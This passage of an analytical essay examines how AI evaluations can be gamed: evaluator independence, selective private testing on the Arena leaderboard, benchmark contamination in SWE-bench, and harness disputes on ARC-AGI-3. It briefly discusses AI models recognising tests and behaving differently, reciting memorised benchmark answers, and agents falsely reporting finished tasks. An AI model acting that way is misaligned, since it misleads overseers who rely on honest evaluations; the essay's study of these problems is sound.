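Control of the fund would therefore matter more than its size. Koivula and Tlaie want an independent nonprofit to run it, with advice from industry and civil society. They also suggest that the Frontier Model Forum could start it by gathering the founding members and providing the first money. The Forum's members, who are developers, could then influence the rules on which assessors qualify. A developer that cannot choose its own evaluator could still gain by helping to keep the harshest ones off the list.

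Assigning evaluators at random would make it harder for developers to shop for a favorable one, but it needs enough candidates. CNBC describes the evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have turned to as a handful of small groups, and their skills differ. A lottery between METR and SecureBio, for instance, could send a biology evaluation to METR even though SecureBio is the one that specializes in biology. A separate lottery for each speciality would avoid this mistake but might have only one or two entrants. A developer that faced the same two evaluators every year could try to win favor with both.

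Consortia might help. Brundage and colleagues suggest that evaluators who lack some expertise could work together or subcontract parts of the job. A fund could choose a lead evaluator at random from all the organisations that can manage an assessment and let it bring in specialists. The developer would know most of the likely specialists in advance, but not who would weigh their findings.

Rotation limits how long an evaluator can depend on one developer. Koivula and Tlaie would require a change of assessor after a set period, just as listed companies in the United Kingdom must change auditors. Rotation helps less when there are few evaluators. If four evaluators take turns serving two years each, each waits six years before returning to the same developer, but if there are only two, each waits just two years and has more reason to stay on good terms with the developer.

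Rotation also loses experience, because each new evaluator needs time to learn how a developer's models, records and teams work. Overlapping terms would reduce this loss, since the outgoing evaluator could teach its successor. Brundage and colleagues also recommend cooling-off periods when people move in either direction between developers and auditors. These involve the same tradeoff, because a longer wait protects independence but keeps someone out of a small workforce for longer.

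With so few evaluators, repeating part of the work may be more practical than constantly reassigning it. Suppose an evaluator reports 200 test results, of which 20 are wrong in the developer's favour. If a second evaluator reruns 20 of the tests, chosen at random, there is about an 89% chance that they include at least one of the wrong results. This takes a tenth of the runs, and the first evaluator does not know which results will be checked. But rerunning tests would not reveal that a test had been left out, and it works poorly if a model's answers vary a lot between attempts.

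None of these reforms gives the evaluator a right of access. In Gujarat the law already required the audits, so a plant that disliked its auditor could not refuse to be audited. An AI developer outside a mandatory scheme can reject the evaluator the fund chooses, or accept it and provide very little information. Koivula and Tlaie recommend a protected channel for assessors to report interference, and sanctions for companies that retaliate. A voluntary fund could publicize the interference or expel the company, but expulsion would do little to deter a developer that wants fewer evaluations.

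## Private trials and selective reporting on leaderboards

Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena and then Arena, is the best-known leaderboard that ranks models by public vote. Thousands of strangers do the judging, so no developer can choose or hire them all. But the operator decides which models to show, how often to show them and which results to publish, and developers can benefit from those decisions without influencing any voters.

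### How votes become ratings

A visitor to Arena types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models, and votes for the better one or declares a tie. LMSYS, the research group that started Arena with a Berkeley laboratory in 2023, wanted a constant stream of new prompts because models may have seen a fixed test's questions during training (LMSYS, 2024).

Ranking models by how often they win would favour those that met weak opponents. Arena instead uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method that gives each AI model a positive strength π and assumes that:

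P(A beats B) = π_A / (π_A + π_B)

A computer finds the strength, π, of each model that makes the recorded votes most likely, then converts it to a rating of 400 × log₁₀(π) plus a constant. If model A wins 60% of its votes against model B, A is 1.5 times as strong and rated about 70 points higher. If B has the same advantage over model C, the formula predicts that A would win about 69% of votes against C, even if A and C were never compared.

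Each rating contains some chance error, because a different set of visitors would have voted differently. With about 1,200 votes against evenly matched opponents, the standard error is roughly 10 points. A model with a true lead of 10 points wins only 51.4% of votes against its rival, so chance can easily reverse the order of two similar models.

### Testing in private

Under its 2024 policy, LMSYS let developers test unreleased models under anonymous labels. It privately gave the developer the model's rating and a sample of up to 20% of the votes, then removed the model. The developer could also withdraw the model early. This service is useful because developers can learn what real users think of a model before launch without revealing their plans.

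The policy did not say how many versions of a model a developer could test at once, so a developer could enter ten, compare their private ratings and release only the highest-rated one. Until 2025, Arena announced the released model on the leaderboard once it had 2,000 votes, counted from the start of testing, so the public score could include the votes the developer had used to pick the model.

### What selection alone is worth

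Suppose a developer tests N variants that are all equally good. Each rating equals the true value plus an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation s. The developer publishes the highest rating.

With two variants, the higher error equals the average of the two errors plus half the gap between them. The expected average is zero and the expected gap is 2s/√π, so the published score exceeds the true score by s/√π on average, or about 0.56s.

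For larger N, the chance that every error is below some value x is Φ(x/s)ᴺ, where Φ(x/s) is the chance that a single error is below x. This gives the distribution of the highest error, whose average is the expected bias.

| Variants tested | Expected bias | Bias if s = 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.85s | 8 |
| 10 | 1.54s | 15 |
| 27 | 2.0s | 20 |

The first few variants bring most of the gain. A gain of twenty points can change the ranking. If one developer tests 27 variants, each with a true rating of 1,200 points, and a rival enters a single model with a true rating of 1,215, the weaker developer will rank higher roughly two times in three.

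Error bars do not account for this selection. A 95% confidence interval normally misses the true value one time in twenty. If a developer tests 27 equally good variants and reports only the highest score, the interval around that score misses about half the time, because the highest score is the one that chance inflated most.

Variants usually do differ in quality, and then testing many of them also brings a real gain. Let the true ratings of the variants vary with standard deviation σ. The best score now exceeds the family's average by more, but only a share σ²/(σ² + s²) of the excess is real. With 27 variants and s = 10, the averages are:

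| Spread in true quality, σ | Lead of the best score over the family's average | Real part | False part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| 10 | 28 | 14 | 14 |
| 20 | 45 | 36 | 9 |

A fresh test of the chosen variant separates the two parts. The error in the new score is unrelated to why the developer chose that variant, so on average the new score equals the variant's true rating, with the false part removed and the real part kept.

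Collecting new votes removes the bias completely only if the operator discards the old ones. If the operator pools them, the bias shrinks in proportion to the old votes' share of the total. A 20-point bias from 1,200 test votes falls to 10 points after 1,200 new votes and to 5 points after 3,600 new votes.

### The Leaderboard Illusion

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) gives the fullest account of private testing. It combines several sources covering 2 million votes on 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. Many of the researchers work at Cohere, a developer whose models compete on Arena. They disclose this and say they began the study because they suspected Arena was showing a Cohere model less often than its rivals.

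Singh and colleagues looked for private variants by collecting about 5,800 battles (Arena's term for head-to-head comparisons) from January to March 2025. They counted 27 from Meta before the release of its Llama 4 models, and 10 from Google. Meta's total was 43 when they included Arena's separate leaderboard for models that interpret images. The small company Reka had one, and academic laboratories had none. Singh and colleagues could not see the private ratings, so they could not measure how much Meta gained from choosing among its variants.

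"The Leaderboard Illusion" reports a trial from March 2025 in which researchers submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a Cohere model, without telling Arena that they were the same. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. The researchers also submitted two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, both serious candidates for release. These scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

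The first pair shows roughly how much scores vary by chance. The confidence intervals of about 20 points on either side imply a standard error of around 10, so a 17-point gap between identical models is unremarkable. The 38-point gap between the larger versions is harder to attribute to chance, so voters probably did prefer one of them. Four submissions are too few to measure an average gain from private testing, but they illustrate both kinds of gain in the calculation above.

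#### Unequal access to users' prompts

Private testing also gives developers data, because a developer that runs its model on its own servers receives every prompt that Arena's users send to that model. A developer whose model runs on someone else's servers may have to ask Arena for 20% of the data involving its model. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, received 29.7% combined.

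Part of the difference came from how often Arena showed each model. On their busiest days, individual models from Google or OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of battles, compared with 3.3% for Reka. Providers also receive more prompts when they test more variants. Singh and colleagues' own share rose from 5.9% with one variant to 19.4% with three.

Old prompts are useful to developers because users repeat themselves. In a sample of 197,217 conversations, about a fifth of the prompts were duplicates or near-duplicates, and 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 reappeared word for word in January. A developer with many prompts from one month can therefore partly prepare a model for the next, although this is a milder problem than training on the questions of a fixed test.

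To test how much such preparation could help, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model that differed only in their training data. Data from Arena made up 0% of the first copy's training data, 30% of the second's and 70% of the third's. They then used OpenAI's GPT-4o to judge each copy against Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena's users.

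| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU, a general knowledge test |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while the knowledge score fell slightly. If human voters had agreed with the judge, the gain would have equaled about 200 points on Arena's scale, far more than luck could add to the score of the best of 27 variants. The experiment did not test whether a developer without Arena data could get some of the same benefit from other conversations with users. It also does not show that any developer trained on its Arena prompts to raise its rank, though Singh and colleagues think this is likely.

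#### Retired models

Singh and colleagues found that Arena had nearly stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, though it officially listed only 47 as retired. This can distort ratings if users' requests change. In a simulation with four models and two kinds of task, they retired one model before the second kind became common, and the final ranking of all four changed. For instance, a model that is good at coding could keep a low rating because Arena retired it before coding prompts became popular.

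They object that open models were retired at a higher rate than proprietary ones. The difference was moderate. The retirement rate was 88% for open-weight models, 89% for fully open-source models (whose developers publish more than the model's files) and 80% for proprietary models.

### The dispute over the size of the effect

Arena replied that private testing adds very little to a score. By its analysis, a developer that tests 50 variants with 3,000 votes gains about 11 points, and the gain fades as new votes arrive. Singh and colleagues had simulated a much larger gain, but their paper reports it inconsistently. The summary gives about 100 points from testing 10 variants, while the main text gives about 50 points from 20, even though testing more variants should not reduce the gain.

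Arena's figure of 11 points is a plausible estimate of the part of the gain that comes from chance. With 3,000 votes, a rating's standard error should be about 6 points, so the best of 50 equally good variants would score, on average, about 14 points above its true rating. Ties make the ratings slightly more precise, which brings this figure closer to Arena's.

A gain of 100 points from 10 variants would require the variants' scores to have a standard deviation of about 65 points. Chance error is much smaller than that, so most of the gain would have to come from variants that voters preferred. Arena objects that Singh and colleagues chose the spread arbitrarily, and the 100-point figure is indeed weak evidence about the real leaderboard. Nobody outside the developers and Arena knows how much Meta's 27 variants differed.

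Arena defends the real gain as a benefit because a good benchmark should help developers find their best models. This is reasonable if "best" means preferred by Arena's voters. But those voters may reward a friendly tone or an impressive layout more than accuracy, and a developer that picks among variants by their votes will get more of whatever they reward. According to The Decoder, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy grew suspicious of the rankings when a Gemini model led by a wide margin but did worse in his own use than a lower-ranked Claude model.

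The two sides in the dispute over the identical copies are partly arguing about different things. Arena points out that the two confidence intervals overlap, so the scores are not evidence of a difference in quality. Singh and colleagues accept that the models were the same, but object that a developer could have published the score of 1,069 and withdrawn the 1,052.

Some of the other disagreements are about definitions. Arena said the researchers had wrongly counted open models as 8.8% of the leaderboard, when its own statistics put them at 40.9%. The lower figure covers only fully open-source models. With open-weight models added, Singh and colleagues' estimates total 38.6%. Arena also objected to describing the training result as a gain on Chatbot Arena, because it was measured on ArenaHard, which uses fixed prompts and an AI judge. This is a fair criticism of the experiment, although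 Singh and colleagues note that ArenaHard's rankings correlate very closely with Arena's.

Arena had disclosed only part of its private testing practice. As Arena points out, its policy had described anonymous tests since March 2024. But the policy did not mention testing many variants in parallel, and Arena's promise to state this explicitly in future suggests that the old wording was unclear. Arena says any developer could submit as many variants as capacity allowed, and that it helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in early 2025, two to three times as many as laboratories such as OpenAI or xAI. But a developer that did not know this was allowed would have benefited little, and a small laboratory may not have 27 variants to test.

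### Llama 4 Maverick

Meta released Llama 4 in early April 2025, and one of its models, Maverick, went straight to second place on Arena. Users were puzzled because the Maverick they could download did not seem that good. The likely explanation, according to *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, is that Meta had entered a slightly different version, "optimized for conversationality". Arena later tested the public version, which came 32nd.

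Meta mentioned in its launch material that the Arena entry was an experimental chat version, but a reader of the leaderboard could easily miss this. Arena changed its policy and said that Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was a customised model.

Choosing the luckiest of 27 variants would hardly explain a gap of thirty places. Voters probably did prefer the chat version, and fresh votes would have confirmed its high rating. The score misled readers because they took it for a different model's score. To prevent this, an operator has to check that the model it ranked is the one the public can use.

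### Arena's current rules

Singh and colleagues asked Arena to publish every private score permanently and to limit how many variants a developer could test at once, perhaps to three. They also asked it to retire open and proprietary models at equal rates, to choose which models to show based on how uncertain their ratings were, and to list every model it removed.

Arena has adopted some of this. It now keeps a public list of retired models. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, since 18 September 2025 it has also labelled a score "preliminary" if users voted on the model before its release. The label stays until enough new votes come in. Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, does not say how many are enough, or whether Arena then drops the earlier votes. If it keeps them, some of the bias remains after the label is removed. Arena can exclude earlier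 votes, as it did in July 2026 when it rescored Claude Fable 5 on several leaderboards using only votes from that month onwards. The changelog gives no reason for the change.

The policy also addresses the problem that Maverick exposed. A developer that wants a leaderboard score before a model's general release must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. Arena removes the model if the two turn out to differ. An earlier version of the policy, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), let the developer of a public model choose the system prompt, the standing instructions that shape its answers. The current text omits that permission, which would have let a developer make its model answer in a different style on Arena than in its product.

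The policy still lets developers test several variants, see the results privately and withdraw the weaker ones, with no fixed limit beyond what Arena's system can handle. Up to 80% of battles may include an unreleased model, so private testing can take up much of voters' time.

Arena has some reason not to publish every private score. Doing so would reveal experiments that developers may never release, and some developers would stop testing and lose useful feedback. Publishing only the number of variants behind each released model would reveal much less. A reader who knew a developer had tested 27 variants, each with a standard error of 10 points, could allow for up to about 20 points of luck. A register of all runs would give readers more information, but publishing the count alone would be an easy improvement.

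Arena also says it reweights votes so that ratings stay unbiased however often it shows each model. This may well correct the ratings, but developers whose models Arena shows most still collect the most prompts.

### A leaderboard with paying customers

In 2024 LMSYS said that Chatbot Arena was supported only by unconditional gifts of money, cloud credits and free access to models. Chatbot Arena became a company in April 2025. A month later, investors put in $100 million at a reported valuation of $600 million, according to Verdict's *Chatbot Arena secures $100m to enhance AI platform* (2025).

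Arena began selling evaluations in September 2025. In its funding announcement the following January, LMArena (2026) named OpenAI, Google and xAI among the developers it works with. Roof and Drew, in *AI Evaluation Startup LMArena Valued at $1.7 Billion in New Funding Round*, also list Microsoft as a customer. By June, The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses, just became a 100 million dollar* (2026) put annualised revenue at $100 million. UA.News' *Arena raises $200 million at a $3.1 billion valuation* reports that investors valued the company at $3.1 billion in October. Arena's customers pay for what they use, so a dissatisfied developer can cut its spending quickly.

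Arena cannot simply sell a customer a higher place, because the public casts the votes and Arena releases its ranking code and part of its data. No source cited here has found that a paying customer received a better rank. But Arena has discretion over which votes to filter out, which models to retire and how to correct for voters' biases, and it explains many such changes in its changelog. In May 2026, for example, it began to correct for voters' tendency to favour the answer on the left, which is sensible but still changes scores.

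Customers may also benefit indirectly. They buy analysis of what Arena's users like, which can help them build models those users will vote for. A paying developer could then rise in the rankings even if Arena treats every vote the same.

The rankings now cover safety as well as popularity. On 8 October 2026 Arena launched an Alignment Index, which uses records of people's work with AI agents to rate models on how often they take unauthorised actions, attribute claims to the wrong source or falsely say they have finished a task. Several OpenAI models lead the preliminary ranking, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 is sixth. Judging whether an action was unauthorised takes more interpretation than counting votes, although this order is not evidence that Arena favours a customer. IT之家's *短短 10 个月几乎翻倍，AI 模型评测平台 Arena 估值升至 31 亿美元* quotes Arena as saying that the world needs a neutral third party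 to check AI in real use, but Arena's dependence on developers' fees makes it harder for the company to fill that role.

### Baidu and the fixed test

Developers were testing many versions against leaderboards before chatbots existed. In the ImageNet competition, programs named the objects in photographs, and entrants could send their answers to a server that scored them against hidden labels. The rules allowed two submissions a week. In June 2015 the organisers announced that a team at the Chinese company Baidu had used at least 30 accounts to submit at least 200 times in under six months. They asked Baidu to stay out for a year. Baidu apologised and dismissed the team's leader.

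Baidu reported an error rate of 4.58%, just ahead of Google's 4.82%. With 100,000 test images, chance typically shifts a program's measured error rate by about 0.07 percentage points, so the luckiest of 200 equally good programs would look about 0.18 points better than it was, which is most of Baidu's 0.24-point lead. Luck probably helped Baidu less than this, because versions of one program make many of the same mistakes, but Baidu could also have gained by using each score to decide what to try next.

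The result was harder to correct on ImageNet than it is on Arena, because every ImageNet entry was tested on the same images, while Arena's visitors keep casting new votes. A fixed test needs some way to limit what entrants learn from their scores.

### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt (2015) first demonstrated in *The Ladder* how much an entrant can learn from leaderboard scores. In a contest with 4,000 hidden yes-or-no answers, an entrant who knows nothing can submit many lists of random guesses and keep those that score above 50%. Each of these lists is only slightly better than chance, but taking a majority vote among them on every question combines their small advantages into a higher score.

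By a rough calculation, a final entry built from 1,000 random lists would score about 61% on the leaderboard, while the luckiest single list would score less than 53%. Both would score 50% on new questions, because the entrant has learned only about the answers to the leaderboard's questions. Blum and Hardt ran such an attack on a copy of the scoring system used by Kaggle, a company that hosts machine learning contests, and the leaderboard quickly became badly wrong.

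Their remedy, the Ladder, gives an entrant a new score only when it clearly beats that entrant's previous best. It works as follows:

1. The organiser sets a margin, such as 1 percentage point, and records the entrant's lowest error so far.
2. When a new submission arrives, the organiser computes its error privately.
3. If the error is lower than the recorded best by more than the margin, the organiser rounds it to the nearest multiple of the margin, announces it and records it as the new best.
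4. Otherwise the organiser repeats the old best.

| Submission | Actual error | What the entrant sees |
|---|---|---|
| First | 30.0% | 30% |
| Second | 29.6% | 30% |
| Third | 30.8% | 30% |
| Fourth | 28.4% | 28% |

The entrant cannot tell that the second submission did slightly better than the first and the third slightly worse, so the attack lacks the information it needs to sort lucky guesses from unlucky ones. With a margin of 1 point, the score can also improve only about 100 times before the error reaches zero, however many times someone submits.

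This restriction greatly improves the guarantee. An attack can push the error of Kaggle's leaderboard up in proportion to √(k/n), where k is the number of submissions and n is the number of test questions. The Ladder's worst-case error grows only as the cube root of log(k)/n. Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 multiplies Kaggle's error under attack by 10 and the Ladder's worst-case error by about 1.26.

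The margin can be hard to choose in advance, so Blum and Hardt also designed a version that sets it automatically from the chance variation between two submissions. They tested the Ladder on 1,785 submissions from a Kaggle contest on judging the quality of photographs. Its rankings were nearly the same as Kaggle's, and the few changes among the top ten were too small to be statistically significant, so the Ladder would have done honest entrants little harm. The contest had suffered little overfitting, however, so it was a better test of whether the Ladder harms honest entrants than of whether it prevents overfitting.

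The Ladder is weaker when one entrant has many accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the amount of test data needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts, so an organiser facing an entrant with 30 accounts, as Baidu had, might need 30 times as much. Blum and Hardt suggest comparing every submission with the scores already on the leaderboard instead of with the same account's previous best. This removes the advantage of extra accounts, but an entrant far from the top may get less useful feedback.

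Arena could use a similar rule for private tests and tell a developer only when a variant clearly beats the developer's previous best. The developer would then learn less from chance differences between variants. But it would still receive users' prompts through its own servers, and Arena would have to withhold the kind of detailed feedback it now sells.

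## Gaming published tests, and what secret questions change

The Ladder limits what entrants can learn from their scores, but it helps little if they have already seen the questions. Many AI benchmarks are fully public, so anyone can download the questions, the answers and the scoring rule.

Once an evaluator has fixed and published its criteria, a developer has little left to bargain over. The developer can still ask for a different rule, but any change applies to every model, and readers can usually see it.

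The same openness helps a developer prepare for the test instead of improving what the test is supposed to measure. The developer can train a model on the questions, or on thousands of imitations of them until the model handles the format well and little else. It can also build a system that recognises the test and behaves differently during it.

American law schools have similarly gamed the rankings of the magazine *U.S. News*, which publishes its formula, without needing to persuade anyone at the magazine to bend a rule. *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) reports that schools admitted fewer full-time students to raise their median test scores, and created make-work jobs for their own graduates to improve their employment figures.

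### Volkswagen's test mode

American regulators used to judge a car's exhaust mainly in a laboratory, where the car ran on rollers through a published schedule of speeds. Every manufacturer faced the same schedule and the same limits. Volkswagen fitted its diesel cars with software that monitored steering, speed, air pressure and how long the engine had been running. When these matched the official test, the car ran its emission controls fully. On the road it switched to a mode that emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency, which made the case public in September 2015. Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

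The laboratory results were wrong about ordinary driving because Volkswagen could predict the test conditions exactly. This was possible even with accurate instruments and without lenient staff. Researchers at West Virginia University had exposed the discrepancy by using portable equipment to measure emissions from three diesel cars on public roads. Two of the cars, both Volkswagens, far exceeded the limit. Since 2017 the European Union has also required a road test for new types of car. The EU sets the limit in advance, but traffic and weather vary, so a manufacturer cannot foresee every acceleration.

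An AI model could behave differently under test without anyone programming it to, if its training happened to reward that. Evidence that a model recognises a test is easier to find. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that makes puzzles for testing AI, describes an example in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Its older puzzles show coloured grids, which models receive as grids of numbers. The foundation's prompt to Google's Gemini 3 mentioned neither the puzzles' name nor which number stood for which colour. In its reasoning, the model still called 3 green and 6 magenta, which matches the puzzles' colour code.

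The foundation concludes that Gemini's training data probably contained a lot of material from these puzzles, whether or not Google intended this. Unlike Volkswagen's cars, the model was not hiding anything. But the puzzles were meant to measure how well a model handles unfamiliar problems, and a model trained on many similar puzzles may do well without that ability.

### Two audits of coding benchmarks

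Contamination occurs when a model's training data includes test items or their answers. It can happen without any intention to cheat, because developers train models on much of the public internet and many benchmarks come from there.

SWE-bench, a coding benchmark from 2023, takes its tasks from bugs that programmers reported and fixed in 12 open-source projects. The model receives the bug report and the old code, and has to write a fix that passes tests from the original repair, which it cannot see. In 2024 OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 of these tasks, three to a task, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. AI developers then quoted scores on it at most major releases.

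In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting those scores. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks, 27.6% of the set, that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each task, and they found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of the audited tasks. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that a correct fix did not need. One test required a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentioned, so a correct solution that used another name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description did not specify.

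The 59.4% figure applies only to tasks that were difficult for o3, and it amounts to 82 tasks, or 16.4% of all 500. A model that solved every other task and none of these would score 83.6%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, so a model that didn't game the tests had little room to improve. Because the audit covered only difficult tasks, it was also a poor way to find tests that let bad fixes through.

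OpenAI first suspected contamination when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the description did not clearly ask for, and the model's reasoning included, from memory, roughly which version of the software had introduced it. Those 31 tasks are worth 6.2 points on the benchmark, and the best score had risen by 6 points in the previous six months. Some of the solutions may have been good guesses, and some tasks may have been easier than the engineers thought, but memorization alone could produce a gain of that size.

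OpenAI then used GPT-5 to probe three models for memorized content on every task, over 15 turns. GPT-5 was given the original fix, so for the strongest cases another model checked that its prompts had not revealed too much. GPT-5.2 reproduced one fix from a fragment of the task description. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash recited a task and its solution when given only the task's identification number. All three had therefore been trained on at least some of the answers. OpenAI published examples but no count for each model, so readers cannot tell from the audit which developer's scores contamination had inflated most.

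OpenAI has a conflict of interest over SWE-bench Verified. It assembled, competed on and audited the benchmark, used such measurements in its own safety framework, and recommended a successor. A company in that position could retire a test as soon as its rivals pulled ahead. But the audit included damaging evidence about OpenAI's own model, and because the tasks are public, a competitor can check whether a test requires a function name that the task never mentions. Outsiders still had no control over when OpenAI did the audit or which successor it promoted.

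The successor, SWE-bench Pro, has longer tasks. The best pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI audited this benchmark too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents then investigated those tasks, and a researcher made the final decision that 200 were broken. Five experienced engineers per task also reviewed them and judged 249 broken. OpenAI put the share of broken tasks at about 30% and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark.

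By these numbers, models were passing many broken tasks. A pass rate of 80.3% means 587 passes, but the engineers counted only 482 sound tasks, so at least 105 passes were on broken ones. By the agents' count, at least 56 were. This is partly because some faults make a task easier. The engineers thought 9.4% of the tasks had tests that checked too little, so an incomplete fix could pass, while the agents put this at 4.1%. Models may have passed other broken tasks by guessing or remembering an unstated requirement. Nobody gave the 445 unflagged tasks the same scrutiny, so the true share of broken tasks may be higher.

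The engineers and the agents applied the same definitions of a broken task and still differed by 49 tasks. A benchmark that a computer scores without discretion therefore depends on the judgements people made when they chose the tasks and wrote the tests. Developers cannot sway the scoring, but errors in those judgements affect every score and help some models more than others.

### The two ARC-AGI-3 harnesses

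The ARC Prize Foundation's newest benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, shows that a published rule can work even when a powerful developer objects to it. The benchmark consists of small puzzle games on a 64-by-64 grid. Players get no instructions and have to work out the rules and the goal. The foundation tried each game on ten members of the public and considered only games that at least two of them could finish.

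For each level that a model completes, it receives the score

S = (h/a)²

where h is the number of actions a typical successful human needed and a is the number the model needed. (A cap limits the credit for beating the human.) A model that takes 20 actions where the human took 10 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. Later levels carry more weight than the easy early ones. Because all of this was public from the start, no developer could argue afterwards that its slow but successful model deserved more credit.

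The foundation also announced that the official leaderboard would give every model the same short prompt and no special harness. It had seen researchers build harnesses for three of the public games. One, from Duke University, raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. Such a score would mostly reflect the work of the people who built the harness. The official leaderboard excludes scores on the 25 public games for the same reason. The foundation released a program that gets 100% on all of them by replaying human moves.

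When the benchmark launched in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5% under these conditions. By July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8%, and OpenAI thought the rule was lowering its score. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official software discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The software also dropped the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. OpenAI used two settings from its ordinary service for programmers. One keeps the reasoning, and the other, called compaction, summarises old material so that it still fits. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much output as before.

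Both sides had a reasonable case. Customers use Sol with these settings, so a test without them underestimates the product. But if every developer brings its own memory system, a difference between two scores may come from the memory rather than the model. François Chollet, a co-founder of the foundation, replied that harnesses made for the benchmark were off limits, but that general settings open to all customers were acceptable if the foundation reported them clearly. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he also mentioned "a lot of back and forth with OpenAI" about how to test its models. The two scores behind that headline aren't directly comparable, because Sol's 38.3% is from the public games and Claude Opus 5's official 30.2% is from hidden ones.

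When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, the ARC Prize Foundation tested it with two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every developer's model the same minimal interface and lets the model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses the developer's own context management. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the score and cost at six levels of reasoning effort.

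| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Provider Adapter score | Standard cost, to the nearest $100 | Provider Adapter cost, to the nearest $100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

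The harness mattered more than the amount of reasoning. Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning on its developer's harness than with maximum reasoning on the common one. The two headline figures, 62.7% and 99.9%, are the best results in their columns and come from different levels of reasoning effort. The foundation runs each setting only once, so small differences within a column mean little.

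ARC Prize said the Standard harness was for comparing developers, while the other measured how well a model does with the features its developer designed for it. OpenAI had thus won a change in how the foundation tests models, but the old result remained. If the foundation had replaced its harness instead, the score would have appeared to jump from Sol's 7.8% to Astra's 99.9%, and nobody could have said how much of the gain came from the new software. On the Standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large gain.

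Labels only help people who read them. The programmer Simon Willison reported both figures, but the comparison of 99.9% with 7.8% still spread widely. TNW admitted in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that it had published the comparison too. It also reported that *Fortune* had compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch post and found that five other figures had changed after publication, including three scores for Anthropic's models. OpenAI said that most evaluations vary by a few points depending on the run and setup. That may be true, but readers could see what had changed on ARC-AGI-3 from the table, whereas they had to rely on a reporter with archived copies to learn about the other changes.

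A published rule also lets outsiders notice when the evaluator departs from it. ARC Prize's testing policy says that no run on the hidden games may cost more than $10,000, yet each of the twelve Astra runs cost more than $17,000. Spending more on an important model may be reasonable, but the policy gives no exception. The foundation openly keeps some discretion over which developers it works with. It normally requires a commercial service to earn more than $10 million a month, reasoning that companies with many customers have less reason to build a model around one benchmark, though small developers may disagree.

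### When to reveal the questions

The foundation hides most of its games, while SWE-bench's tasks are public. Economists have studied when an examiner should keep questions secret and when to publish them. *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (Lazear 2006) starts with the example of drivers and the police.

Suppose a road has 100 stretches and the police can watch 10 of them. The fine for speeding is $200, and a driver would pay up to $15 per stretch to speed. If the police keep their positions secret, speeding on any stretch carries a one-in-ten chance of a fine, which costs her $20 on average, so she obeys the limit everywhere. If the police announce where they will be, she slows down on those 10 stretches and speeds on the other 90.

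The result reverses for a driver in more of a hurry, who would pay $30 per stretch to speed. Under secrecy he speeds on all 100 stretches, since $30 is more than $20, whereas an announcement makes him slow down on 10. Secrecy therefore works for people who need only a small incentive to behave well, while concentrating the incentive works better for those who need a large one.

In a school, the topics on the syllabus correspond to the stretches of road. A student who learns easily will study everything if any topic might be tested, but only the tested topics if the teacher announces them. A student who finds learning hard may give up on a large syllabus, and would learn more if told exactly what the test requires. Lazear concludes that the best rule depends on how difficult learning and monitoring are.

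Leading AI developers probably resemble the able student, because they can afford to improve a model broadly but would save money by preparing only for known questions. A small company with one safety engineer may be more like the struggling student. If it cannot do everything, a published list of the ten most important safeguards could prompt it to do more safety work than a warning that an evaluator might examine anything.

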